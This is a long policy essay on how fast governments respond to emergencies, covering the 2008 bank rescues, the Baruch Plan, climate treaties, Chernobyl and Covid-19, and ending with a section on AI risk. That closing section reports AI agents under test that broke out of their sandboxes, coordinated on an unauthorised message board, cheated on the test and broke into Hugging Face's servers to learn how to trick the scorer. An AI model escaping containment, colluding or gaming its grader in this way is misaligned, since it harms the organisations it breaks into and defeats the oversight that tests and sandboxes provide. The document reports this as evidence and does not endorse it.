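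Also on Tuesday, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that held Lehman's debt, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents on the dollar. Investors pulled roughly $300 billion out of similar funds within days. Those funds bought commercial paper, the short-term debt that ordinary companies use to pay wages and suppliers, so the panic threatened firms that had nothing to do with mortgages. On Friday the Treasury guaranteed the money-market funds.

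### Powers already in the statute book

Congress had not yet voted on any of the September lending. Officials were relying on laws from earlier crises and on the new housing law.

| Legal power | Date | Use in 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act | 1932 | Loans to Bear Stearns, AIG and bond dealers; support for commercial paper |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | 1934 | Guarantee for money-market funds |
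| Federal Reserve currency swaps | 1962 | Dollars for foreign central banks |
| "Systemic risk" exception in deposit insurance law | 1991 | Guarantee of new bank debt |
| Housing and Economic Recovery Act | July 2008 | Takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |

Section 13(3) let the Fed lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the borrower could not get credit elsewhere and offered satisfactory security. The Fed had made only 123 such loans in the 1930s, worth a total of about $1.5 million, and had not used the clause since. Congress had widened it in 1991 so that securities firms could offer ordinary securities as collateral. Lending under the clause peaked at $710 billion in November 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015).

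Using the Exchange Stabilization Fund was bolder, since it was meant to steady the dollar's exchange rate. Treasury lawyers decided that a collapse of the money-market funds would threaten the dollar. Congress soon barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money-market funds again.

Lehman's failure is harder to explain if powers like these were available. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, testified that saving the firm would have meant breaking the law, because Lehman lacked the collateral for a loan large enough to stop the run. The economist Laurence Ball argues in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* that the firm had ample collateral. HousingWire's *Crisis panel chair* reports that Phil Angelides, who chaired the official inquiry, thought officials had made "a conscious policy decision" over several months to let the firm fail.

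The AIG loan weakens the purely legal explanation for letting Lehman fail. The collateral was largely AIG's stakes in its own insurance subsidiaries, which nobody could value precisely over a weekend, though the subsidiaries were profitable and Lehman's property loans were not. Politics probably also mattered, since the Bear Stearns deal had drawn heavy criticism. Under either explanation, the emergency powers were necessary for a fast rescue but did not guarantee one, because the same officials applied the same clause to two firms within 48 hours and reached opposite decisions.

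### Three pages, thirteen days

The Fed could lend, but it could not buy shares in banks or give them money to cover their losses. Until September 2008, officials had dealt with each failing firm separately. The panic persuaded them that they needed a programme for the whole system.

On 20 September Bush asked Congress to let the Treasury buy up to $700 billion of mortgage assets from private firms. The request was three pages long, and one clause would have barred courts from reviewing what the Treasury did. After a week of bargaining, congressional leaders announced a 110-page version with oversight and limits on executive pay. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected it by 228 votes to 205, according to the legal publisher CCH.

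American share prices fell by almost 9% that day. On Wednesday the Senate passed a version of the bill that added tax breaks and higher deposit insurance. The House approved it by 263 to 171 on Friday 3 October, after more than fifty members changed their votes, and Bush signed it within hours. Legislators rarely see the consequences of voting no so quickly, and those considering a precaution against a future disaster don't see them at all.

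The request had described the assets as mortgage-related. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil*, the final law added a second definition, which covered any financial instrument the Treasury thought it necessary to buy after consulting the Fed's chairman. Paulson used it almost immediately to switch from buying mortgage securities to putting capital into banks, because pricing thousands of complicated securities fairly would have taken months, and a dollar of new capital supports many dollars of lending.

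On 13 October Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to the Treasury and asked them to accept a combined $125 billion. Some said they didn't need it. He wanted all nine to take part so that accepting the money would not mark a bank as weak, and the Treasury's talking points included a warning that regulators might force capital on any bank that refused. All nine agreed that day. In return the Treasury received preferred shares with almost no voting rights, which paid a 5% dividend that would rise to 9% after five years.

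### Britain, Ireland and the G20

The British government had announced its own plan to recapitalize banks five days earlier. The chairman of the Royal Bank of Scotland had told the chancellor, Alistair Darling, on 7 October that the bank would run out of money within hours. The next morning the government offered up to £50 billion of capital to British banks, at least £200 billion of short-term lending and a £250 billion guarantee for new bank debt. On 13 October it said it would put £37 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland, Lloyds TSB and HBOS. It eventually invested £45.5 billion in Royal Bank of Scotland, recovered about £35 billion and sold its last shares in May 2025.

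Ireland acted even faster, and its rescue went badly. On the night of 29–30 September 2008, its government guaranteed about €440 billion of debts at six banks, more than twice the country's annual output. Because they decided overnight, ministers had to rely on the information they already had, and they thought the banks were short of cash when they were in fact insolvent. The rescue cost about €64 billion, and in late 2010 Ireland itself had to borrow from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

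Many of the foreign measures were coordinated (Mondaq 2008). Six central banks cut interest rates together on 8 October 2008. The G20, until then a forum for finance ministers and central bankers from large economies, held its first summit of national leaders in Washington on 14–15 November. In London on 2 April 2009, the leaders announced $1.1 trillion of support for the world economy, some of it already promised, including a tripling of the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. They also created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate national regulators. These agreements were easier to reach than a treaty requiring restraint would have been, because each government already wanted to save its own banks and benefited when the others saved theirs.

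### The 2009 stress test

Even after the capital injections, investors in early 2009 did not know how much the banks would lose, and some expected the government to nationalise the largest. Supervisors therefore examined 19 banks at once, between late February and 7 May. According to Bernanke's *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), more than 150 specialists took part, and the 19 banks held two-thirds of American banking assets.

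The test estimated whether each bank would still have enough capital at the end of 2010 if the recession turned out worse than most forecasters expected. The minimum was common capital (broadly, ordinary shareholders' money) equal to 4% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe loans count for less than risky ones. For example, a government bond might be counted at zero and a typical mortgage at half its value.

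A bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $50 billion of common capital has a ratio of 5%. If it loses $60 billion and earns $40 billion over two years in the bad scenario, its capital falls to $30 billion, or 3% if its risk-weighted assets stay the same. It needs $40 billion to meet the 4% floor, so it is $10 billion short.

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimated that the 19 banks it assessed would lose about $600 billion, including 9.1% of their loans, a higher loan loss rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten of the banks had a combined capital shortfall of $185 billion, measured from the end of 2008, but asset sales, share conversions and good first-quarter earnings had already reduced it to $75 billion. Nearly all of the shortfall was in common capital. The banks had virtually no shortfall on a broader measure of capital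 that included the preferred shares the Treasury had bought.

The ten companies had a month to plan how they would raise the capital and until November to raise it. The Treasury would supply capital if private investors refused. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that by November they had added more than $77 billion of common equity. Only GMAC, a car-finance company, needed more public money.

Critics thought the adverse scenario in the 2009 bank stress tests was too mild, and American unemployment that year was higher, averaging 9.3% against the scenario's 8.9%. Investors believed the results anyway, probably because supervisors published figures for each bank, which they normally keep secret, and because the Treasury backed any bank that fell short. Officials also made profitable firms do something unwelcome within months. They could do so because they already had trained examiners, an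 accepted measure of safety and the right to inspect the banks' books, and because the banks depended on them for support.

### What the rescue cost

The 3 October law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The Congressional Budget Office (2024) published a final account of it after the Treasury received the last repayment in September 2023.

| Use of TARP money | Paid out ($bn) | Net cost ($bn; minus means a gain) |
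| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital for banks generally | 205 | −16 |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | 40 | −8 |
| AIG | 68 | 15 |
| Community development lenders | 1 | about 0 |
| Car industry | 80 | 12 |
| Investment partnerships | 19 | −3 |
| Help for mortgage borrowers | 31 | 31 |
| Total | 444 | 31 |

Officials could not have counted on TARP costing so little. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of its cost reached $356 billion in April 2009, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*. That February, a congressional oversight panel had estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for shares and other securities worth about $176 billion. Other public support also contributed to the gain on bank shares. The Congressional Budget Office's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2018) attributes TARP's low cost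 partly to the support that the Fed and other federal programmes were giving the same firms.

The recession cost far more than the rescue. American output fell by about 4% between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2009. Employers cut 8.7 million jobs, unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, and employment did not regain its earlier level until 2014. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas later estimated the lost output at between $6 trillion and $14 trillion.

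### Did it prevent a depression?

Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that twelve of the thirteen most important American financial firms had been at risk of failing within a week or two. In the early 1930s, when the Fed let thousands of banks fail, American output fell by more than a quarter and unemployment reached about 25%. The 2008 shock was comparable in some respects, but the downturn that followed was much milder.

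In 2015, the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi used a model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the financial rescue, the Fed's other measures or the government's extra spending. In their simulation, output fell by nearly 14% instead of 4%, the economy lost about 17 million jobs, and unemployment peaked near 16%. But the figures depend on a model built from decades in which nothing similar had happened, and they combine the effects of the bank rescue and the stimulus.

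The economist John Taylor argued that the government had made the panic worse. He said that measures of stress in lending between banks rose only modestly after Lehman failed, then jumped after Paulson and Bernanke presented their brief, alarming request to Congress. But the run on money-market funds is hard to blame on that request, because it had already begun by 16 September, before the request was made. The government's haphazard treatment of Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG may well have added to the fear, since creditors could not tell which firm it would save next.

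The evidence that public support stopped the run seems much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of the damage avoided. Withdrawals from money-market funds slowed after the guarantee, and banks could sell debt again once the government backed it.

### Moral hazard and fairness

People take more risks when somebody else will bear the losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. After the Bear Stearns rescue, lenders had reason to think the government would protect the creditors of Lehman, an even larger firm, so they had less reason to check what Lehman was doing with their money. *The First Year*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, raises a related objection to the first year of emergency lending. A persistent shortage of cash is often a symptom of deeper problems, and more lending can leave the system more fragile if nobody deals with those problems.

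Defenders of the rescue reply that shareholders of Bear Stearns, AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost most of their money, and that letting the whole system fail would have punished millions of people who had taken no such risks. This is a good answer about shareholders but a weaker one about creditors, most of whom got all their money back. AIG's trading partners, including Goldman Sachs and several European banks, received the full value of their contracts on mortgage securities.

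Homeowners fared worse. The Treasury first set aside $50 billion of TARP money to prevent foreclosures and eventually paid out $31 billion. Its main programme was meant to help three to four million borrowers, but fewer than a million had received a permanent change to their mortgage by the end of 2011. Meanwhile, AIG paid $165 million in bonuses in March 2009, some of them to employees of the division that had nearly destroyed it. The Los Angeles Times' *TARP program to cost U.S. taxpayers $25 billion, CBO says* (2010) called TARP "widely reviled" while reporting how little it would cost.

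Anger at the rescues led Congress to limit the Fed's emergency lending. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 prohibited the Fed from tailoring a loan to one failing firm and required the Treasury secretary's approval for broader emergency programmes. It also gave regulators a new procedure for closing large financial firms in an orderly way. The limits on lending were a reasonable response to moral hazard, but they removed some of the discretion that had made the rescue fast.

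### Warnings before 2008

A 1994 law let the Fed ban unfair mortgage lending, including by firms it did not supervise. Around 2000 one of its governors, Edward Gramlich, urged the chairman, Alan Greenspan, to send examiners into the mortgage companies that banks owned, but Greenspan declined. The Fed issued broad rules under the 1994 law in July 2008, after most subprime lenders had gone out of business. Evidently, officials could leave a legal power unused for fourteen years when no crisis was under way.

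In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether her agency should regulate privately traded derivatives. Greenspan and the Treasury objected, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation, including the kind that later brought down AIG. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned central bankers at their annual conference that the way banks paid their staff encouraged them to take hidden risks, but his audience was largely hostile.

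Such warnings seem more convincing in hindsight than they did at the time. Many economists were more worried about a collapse of the dollar, which did not happen, and nobody could say when mortgage losses would matter.

Lehman is more troubling, because officials monitored the firm from the inside, with daily access, for six months after March 2008. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, told Congress that regulators "failed to ask the right questions" and might have prevented the collapse by making the firm reduce its risks. Courthouse News reports that he also blamed poor cooperation between the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised Lehman, and the Fed, which lacked the authority to do so. The officials' access achieved little because no agency was both able and willing to give Lehman orders.

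### Rules that took longer than the crisis

President Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. The Act left much of the detail to regulators, who had to write about 390 rules, according to the law firm Davis Polk. After six years they had finished roughly 70% of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission did not finish its rule on recovering executives' pay after accounting errors until October 2022.

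Capital requirements have taken even longer. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed on stricter international standards in 2010 and completed them in 2017, but national regulators have to write these into their own rules. In July 2023 American regulators proposed a version of the 2017 standards that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 20%. The proposal failed after opposition from banks, members of Congress and some of the Fed's own governors, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026).

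Regulators tried again on 19 March 2026 with proposals of more than 1,500 pages that would reduce the largest banks' requirements by about 4.8%. Michael Barr, the Fed governor who had led the 2023 effort, voted against them and warned that they would make the financial system riskier. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that some big banks were still pressing for further cuts, while most wanted a quick vote that Democrats could support, so that the changes would be harder for a later administration to reverse.

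In October 2008 the government was offering banks money, and a delay of days could have destroyed them. A capital rule makes banks pay now for protection against a crisis that may be decades away, so every year of delay saves them money. Delay also gives a later government the chance to reverse the decision. The stress test shows that supervisors could move quickly against banks' wishes while the banks needed their help, but that period was short.

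The Fed had still not adopted the capital rules at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The Fed had voted 6–1 on 30 September to change the stress tests. It will now average each bank's results over two years and invite comments on the scenarios and models every year (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banking groups that had sued over the tests dropped their case on 3 December.

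## Emergencies in which states were slow or failed

Whoever chose the four precedents already knew they were successes, a problem social scientists call selection on the outcome. A list of only successes cannot show how often clear stakes lead to fast action, and it is a poor guide to which shared features caused the speed.

Suppose that states faced 50 dangers with clear stakes and acted fast on 10 of them. Anyone who studied only four of those 10 would find fast action every time, although the true rate was one in five. Suppose also that in 8 of the 10 fast cases and 32 of the 40 slow ones, the government knew which firms it had to deal with. The share is 80% in both groups, so knowing the firms made no difference, but it could look important to someone who studied only the fast cases.

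Scholars studying fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan concluded that suppressing trade unions helps a poor country grow. The political scientist Barbara Geddes reported in 1990 that this relationship all but disappeared in a much larger set of developing countries that included slow-growing ones.

Claims that crises bring institutional change often overlook the crises that led to nothing. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. He cites the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. These examples show that new institutions sometimes follow crises, but not how often. States also agreed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 without waiting for a disaster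 in either place.

Studying failures as well as successes makes the account somewhat more accurate. A feature is not enough by itself if a response that had it failed, and it is not necessary if a response without it succeeded.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States built an atomic bomb less than four years after Roosevelt approved serious research. It then spent most of 1946 negotiating with the Soviet Union over how to control the weapon, but the two countries did not reach an agreement.

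The United States was quick to offer a plan for international control of atomic energy. The UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and by March a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had a detailed plan, written largely by Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants. They thought inspections alone would not work, since an inspector who found a uranium plant would still have to establish what its owners intended to do with it. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and all the dangerous plants, which would make it a violation for anyone else to have such a plant. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries so that none would have a decisive head start if the arrangement collapsed.

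President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, mainly because Congress trusted him. On 14 June, as Williams (2005) recounts, Baruch told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". He had toughened the plan so that violators would face certain punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a roughly opposite proposal, under which governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and keep the veto. In December the American plan won ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

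Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. One was the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and its research early, while the United States would hand over its bombs at the end. If the Americans walked away halfway through, they would have lost very little and learned a great deal. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would disarm first and have to trust that nobody was building bombs in secret. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

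Inspection raised a similar difficulty. Inspectors who saw enough to reassure the Americans would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, and the United States could then have bombed the plants. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much, either. Most American officials were looking no more than about ten years ahead and expected to stay in front. General Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin had committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mostly for propaganda.

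Better diplomacy would probably not have changed the result. Critics thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because any serious violation would have ended cooperation at the UN anyway. But a more flexible negotiator would still have had to deal with Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, that one large shock might have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

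Clear stakes did not produce agreement in this case. The whole world knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and only two governments really mattered. But officials were much less clear about the arms race, which was the danger the plan addressed. Some of those who did fear it wanted to use force instead. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening it with war. However, the public was tired of fighting, and at the end of 1947 the United States had only 13 bombs and poor information about targets.

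Control inside the United States came much faster. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. The act put the country's fissile material under a civilian commission. It did not need a rival government's consent, and American companies did not yet have nuclear businesses to lose.

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually cooperated. Hatz summarises an argument that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each power could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. That treaty mainly restrained other countries, and the two governments did not agree to limit their own long-range missiles until 1972, 26 years after Baruch's speech.

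### Climate change

Governments have had plenty of warning about climate change. An 1896 paper linked carbon dioxide to the earth's temperature, and the UN General Assembly asked for a global response in December 1988. In 1992 governments signed a framework convention, which had no binding limits on emissions because the United States resisted them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for industrial countries and took effect in 2005 without the United States.

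Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, asks why the Montreal Protocol on ozone did so much better than the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, when the two problems look alike. In both, long-lived gases from many countries cause harm that is hard to reverse, rich countries did most of the early damage, and no country can solve the problem alone. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, but in July 1997 it voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

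His answer is that American officials weighed each treaty's costs to the United States against its benefits to the country. To see why this matters so much, suppose that ten identical countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 10 to themselves, and that every cut benefits all ten equally.

| Situation | Benefit of one cut to each country | Net gain from cutting alone | Net gain to each if all ten cut |
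| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone, as the United States saw it | 12 | 2 | 110 |
| A prisoner's dilemma | 3 | −7 | 20 |
| Kyoto, as the United States saw it | 0.8 | −9.2 | −2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by leaving the work to the others, but they all gain from an agreement that binds everyone. Sunstein argues that neither the Montreal Protocol nor the Kyoto Protocol had this structure for the United States. By the EPA's figures, the country stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, whereas influential studies suggested that it would lose from Kyoto even if every party complied.

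He does not endorse those studies, and he thinks a better-designed climate agreement would benefit the world. He claims only that officials believed something like their conclusions at the time. The behaviour of European governments gives the theory some support. Britain, which exported CFCs, was among the most reluctant countries on ozone and later among the keenest on greenhouse gases, so a general preference for environmental treaties cannot explain its conduct. It probably also helped the ozone effort that skin cancer is easy to picture and that giving up spray cans cost American consumers almost nothing.

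Magraw (2008) replied that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more extensive the remedies have to be. The objection seems right, and it also helps explain the costs. Unlike CFCs, which came from a handful of companies, greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, cement works, cattle and cleared forests in every country, and in 1997 the cleaner alternatives were mostly expensive.

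All 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their targets, although Sunstein had also expected many countries to break their commitments. Some had to buy credits from abroad, and much of the cut in emissions came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry. The larger problem was that the United States stayed out and China had no limit. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement almost every government has a target, but each chooses its own and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left that agreement twice. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were over 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

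An optimist could reply that the stakes were clear to scientists but never to most voters, who saw gradual harm that fell largely on other people. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the premise about clear stakes much harder to satisfy, since thirty years of agreement among experts was not enough.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions. One requires governments to warn others promptly of an accident whose fallout could cross a border, and the other sets out how countries can request and give emergency help.

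The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, attributes much of this speed to the IAEA. The agency already had both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. Without it, Western governments would have had to persuade the country that had caused the disaster to attend a conference run by its opponents. Even the treaty banning landmines, which its supporters negotiated unusually fast, took 14 months. Nobody can test how the 1986 negotiations would have gone without the IAEA, but the negotiators could also draw on guidelines on warning neighbours and sharing help that the agency had published in 1984 and 1985.

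The conventions required very little of governments, which had to report an accident but did not have to close a reactor or pay for a safer one. Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it left the technical standards to each country. In the financial crisis, governments likewise agreed quickly on emergency measures but argued for years over costly prevention.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to major changes in American regulation but to no treaty. Very little radiation escaped, and the United States could fix the failures by itself. American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and operators around the world copied the idea after Chernobyl. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan, perhaps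 partly because the conventions of 1986 already covered the most obvious gap.

Harm that crosses borders is not enough to produce a strong international response if no institution is in charge. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but the international response was very limited. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

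### Covid-19

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, but most Western governments did little for another six weeks. They then moved very fast. By early April about half the world's people were under some kind of stay-at-home order. On 27 March President Trump signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, and within a year Congress had raised the total to around $5 trillion.

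The American vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, began on 15 May 2020. Its managers worked much as General Groves had. They backed six vaccines based on three technologies, because they could not know which would work, and paid companies to start making doses before the trials had finished. The government would throw away the doses of any vaccine that failed. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but it had a $1.95 billion order if its vaccine succeeded. Regulators authorised that vaccine on 11 December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and Moderna's a week later.

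Vaccine development normally takes years, but Moderna and government scientists had been working on related coronaviruses before the pandemic. Their vaccine entered human trials in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed existed. Warp Speed also missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021, as companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month.

Governments were much worse at sharing vaccines. COVAX, the international scheme to distribute COVID-19 vaccines fairly, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion in January 2022. Wealthy countries had bought most of the early supply for their own citizens. Chatham House cites estimates of 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths worldwide.

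The WHO's members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The agreement gives the WHO no power to enforce it, and the United States did not take part. Negotiators also left the hardest bargain to a later annex, under which countries would hand over samples of new pathogens in return for a share of the resulting vaccines.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes vaccine coordination among its models for a worldwide limit on AI training. This is an awkward choice because governments that were good at funding vaccines did poorly at sharing them with other countries.

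During the pandemic, the same governments faced the same threat at the same time and did well at buying vaccines but badly at sending doses abroad early, so the clarity of the danger cannot explain the difference. Buying vaccines protected a government's own voters, while sending doses abroad early made some of those voters wait.

Lockdowns are the best evidence in this section for optimists about a rapid state response. Governments stopped a vast amount of ordinary activity within weeks, at enormous cost, which many people would have thought impossible in 2019. But each country's lockdown protected its own hospitals whatever its neighbours did, and governments presented the measures as temporary. Restrictions that mainly benefited other countries, or had no end in sight, would have been harder to impose.

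### Policy windows and the five conditions

Political scientists have a standard account of why some shocks change policy and others pass. John Kingdon set it out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three "streams" that run largely independently of one another:

- Problems, which officials notice through disasters, alarming statistics or the failure of an existing policy.
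- Policies, which specialists develop over many years, often before anyone in power is interested.
- Politics, which includes the public mood, elections and the positions of organised interests.

A "policy window" opens when a problem, a solution and favourable politics come together, and it usually closes soon afterwards. Kingdon called the people who connect the three policy entrepreneurs. They often have a favourite solution ready and wait for a problem it could solve. After Chernobyl, the problem was obvious, the IAEA had its guidelines, and the Soviet leadership was trying to appear more open, so Hans Blix, the agency's director, could connect them.

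Kingdon's model explains well why preparation matters, but it predicts very little. It is easy to say that a window was open once a law has passed, but Kingdon gave no way to measure one beforehand. He also studied how issues reach the agenda within one government, which differs from how rival governments reach agreement.

The Option Space draws on Kingdon to ask when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. After looking at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, ozone and Covid-19, it proposes five conditions:

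1. An institution already exists that has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
2. People can tell what caused the harm.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The main governments' incentives are aligned.
5. A technical or legal solution is ready.

Chernobyl met all five conditions, but Three Mile Island did not meet the third. During the pandemic, governments argued over whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory, and their interests diverged once vaccines were scarce. The Baruch Plan, which The Option Space did not examine, offered a detailed solution to a problem whose cause was not in doubt, but the incentives were badly misaligned.

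The study describes the conditions on its list as overlapping "messily" and depending on political accidents, and offers them as a rough map rather than a way to predict events. It covers well-documented cases that people often mention in debates about AI, and leaves out others, such as acid rain and the 1973 oil shock.

The conditions of aligned incentives and available solutions also have problems. It is hard to judge whether incentives were aligned without looking at whether governments agreed, and alignment then can't explain the agreement. Solutions may appear because a rule is coming, as DuPont's substitutes for CFCs did, although The Option Space counts them as ready beforehand. Government subsidies also helped make solar panels about 90% cheaper in the 2010s.

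The list resembles the one Chatham House drew from the three crises it studied. Both studies rely on Covid-19 and cite Chernobyl, so they are hardly independent, and the similarity lends the list only a little support.

### Comparing the cases

The table below compares these cases with the four mobilizations on the three features that seemed to explain speed, as well as on prior institutions and substitutes, meaning affordable replacements for whatever people had to give up. Covid-19 has two rows because governments handled its two tasks very differently.

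| Case | Clear threat | Identifiable actors | Measurable compliance | Substitutes | Prior institutions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | Yes, by late 1941 | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Partly | Fast after a slow start |
| Industrial conversion | Yes, after Pearl Harbor | Yes | Yes | Yes (war contracts) | Partly | Fast after a slow start |
| Montreal Protocol | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Success, 13 years after the warning |
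| Bank rescues | Yes, once the run began | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Fast |
| Baruch Plan | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Failure |
| Climate treaties | Partly | No | Partly | No, at first | Yes | Slow |
| Chernobyl conventions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not needed | Yes | Fast |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Yes, by March 2020 | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Fast |
| Covid-19 vaccine sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Weak |

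Vaccine sharing went badly even though the threat was clear, the governments and companies involved were known, and anyone could count the doses, so those three features together are not enough. Governments can also act without full clarity, as they did when they signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had explained the ozone hole. Institutions seem to speed up action when governments already want to act, but decades of UN climate talks show that institutions cannot make governments want to.

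The availability of substitutes best distinguishes the poor results from the rest. In the three poor cases, complying required governments to give up something valuable that they could not easily replace: a bomb, cheap energy or early protection for their own citizens. In the other six, governments gave up little or could find a replacement. This pattern fits Sunstein's explanation and suggests that what governments must give up to comply matters at least as much as how clear the danger is.

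The pattern is fragile because anyone filling in such a grid already knows how each case ended, and several entries could reasonably be different. DuPont had no replacement for its main refrigerant on sale in 1987, so a stricter judge might write "no" for the Montreal Protocol, and the availability of substitutes would no longer distinguish the successes from the failures.

Chance could also produce a column like this one. There are 84 ways to place three "no" entries among nine rows, and only one matches the three poor results exactly, so a meaningless feature with three "no" entries has a 1 in 84 chance of a perfect match. With five such features to choose from, the chance that at least one matches is about 6%. Historians can easily think of twenty, which raises the chance to about 21%.

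## Whether the danger from AI is clear enough

Officials can be clear about a danger in three ways: they can think serious harm is likely, know what is causing it, and agree on what would prevent it. After Pearl Harbor, the American government was clear in all three ways. In October 2008, the harm was obvious, but the Treasury switched to a different remedy ten days after Congress approved the money. The Montreal negotiators agreed on a remedy while scientists were still arguing about the ozone hole. A government can therefore act despite gaps in its knowledge, although each gap gives opponents something to argue about.

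By December 2026 officials had much better evidence about AI than a year earlier, because AI systems had broken into real organisations without anyone telling them to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks on their own, and put each one in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer. The agents found ways out, exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

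The known harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research then studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a way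 to get the answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their results.

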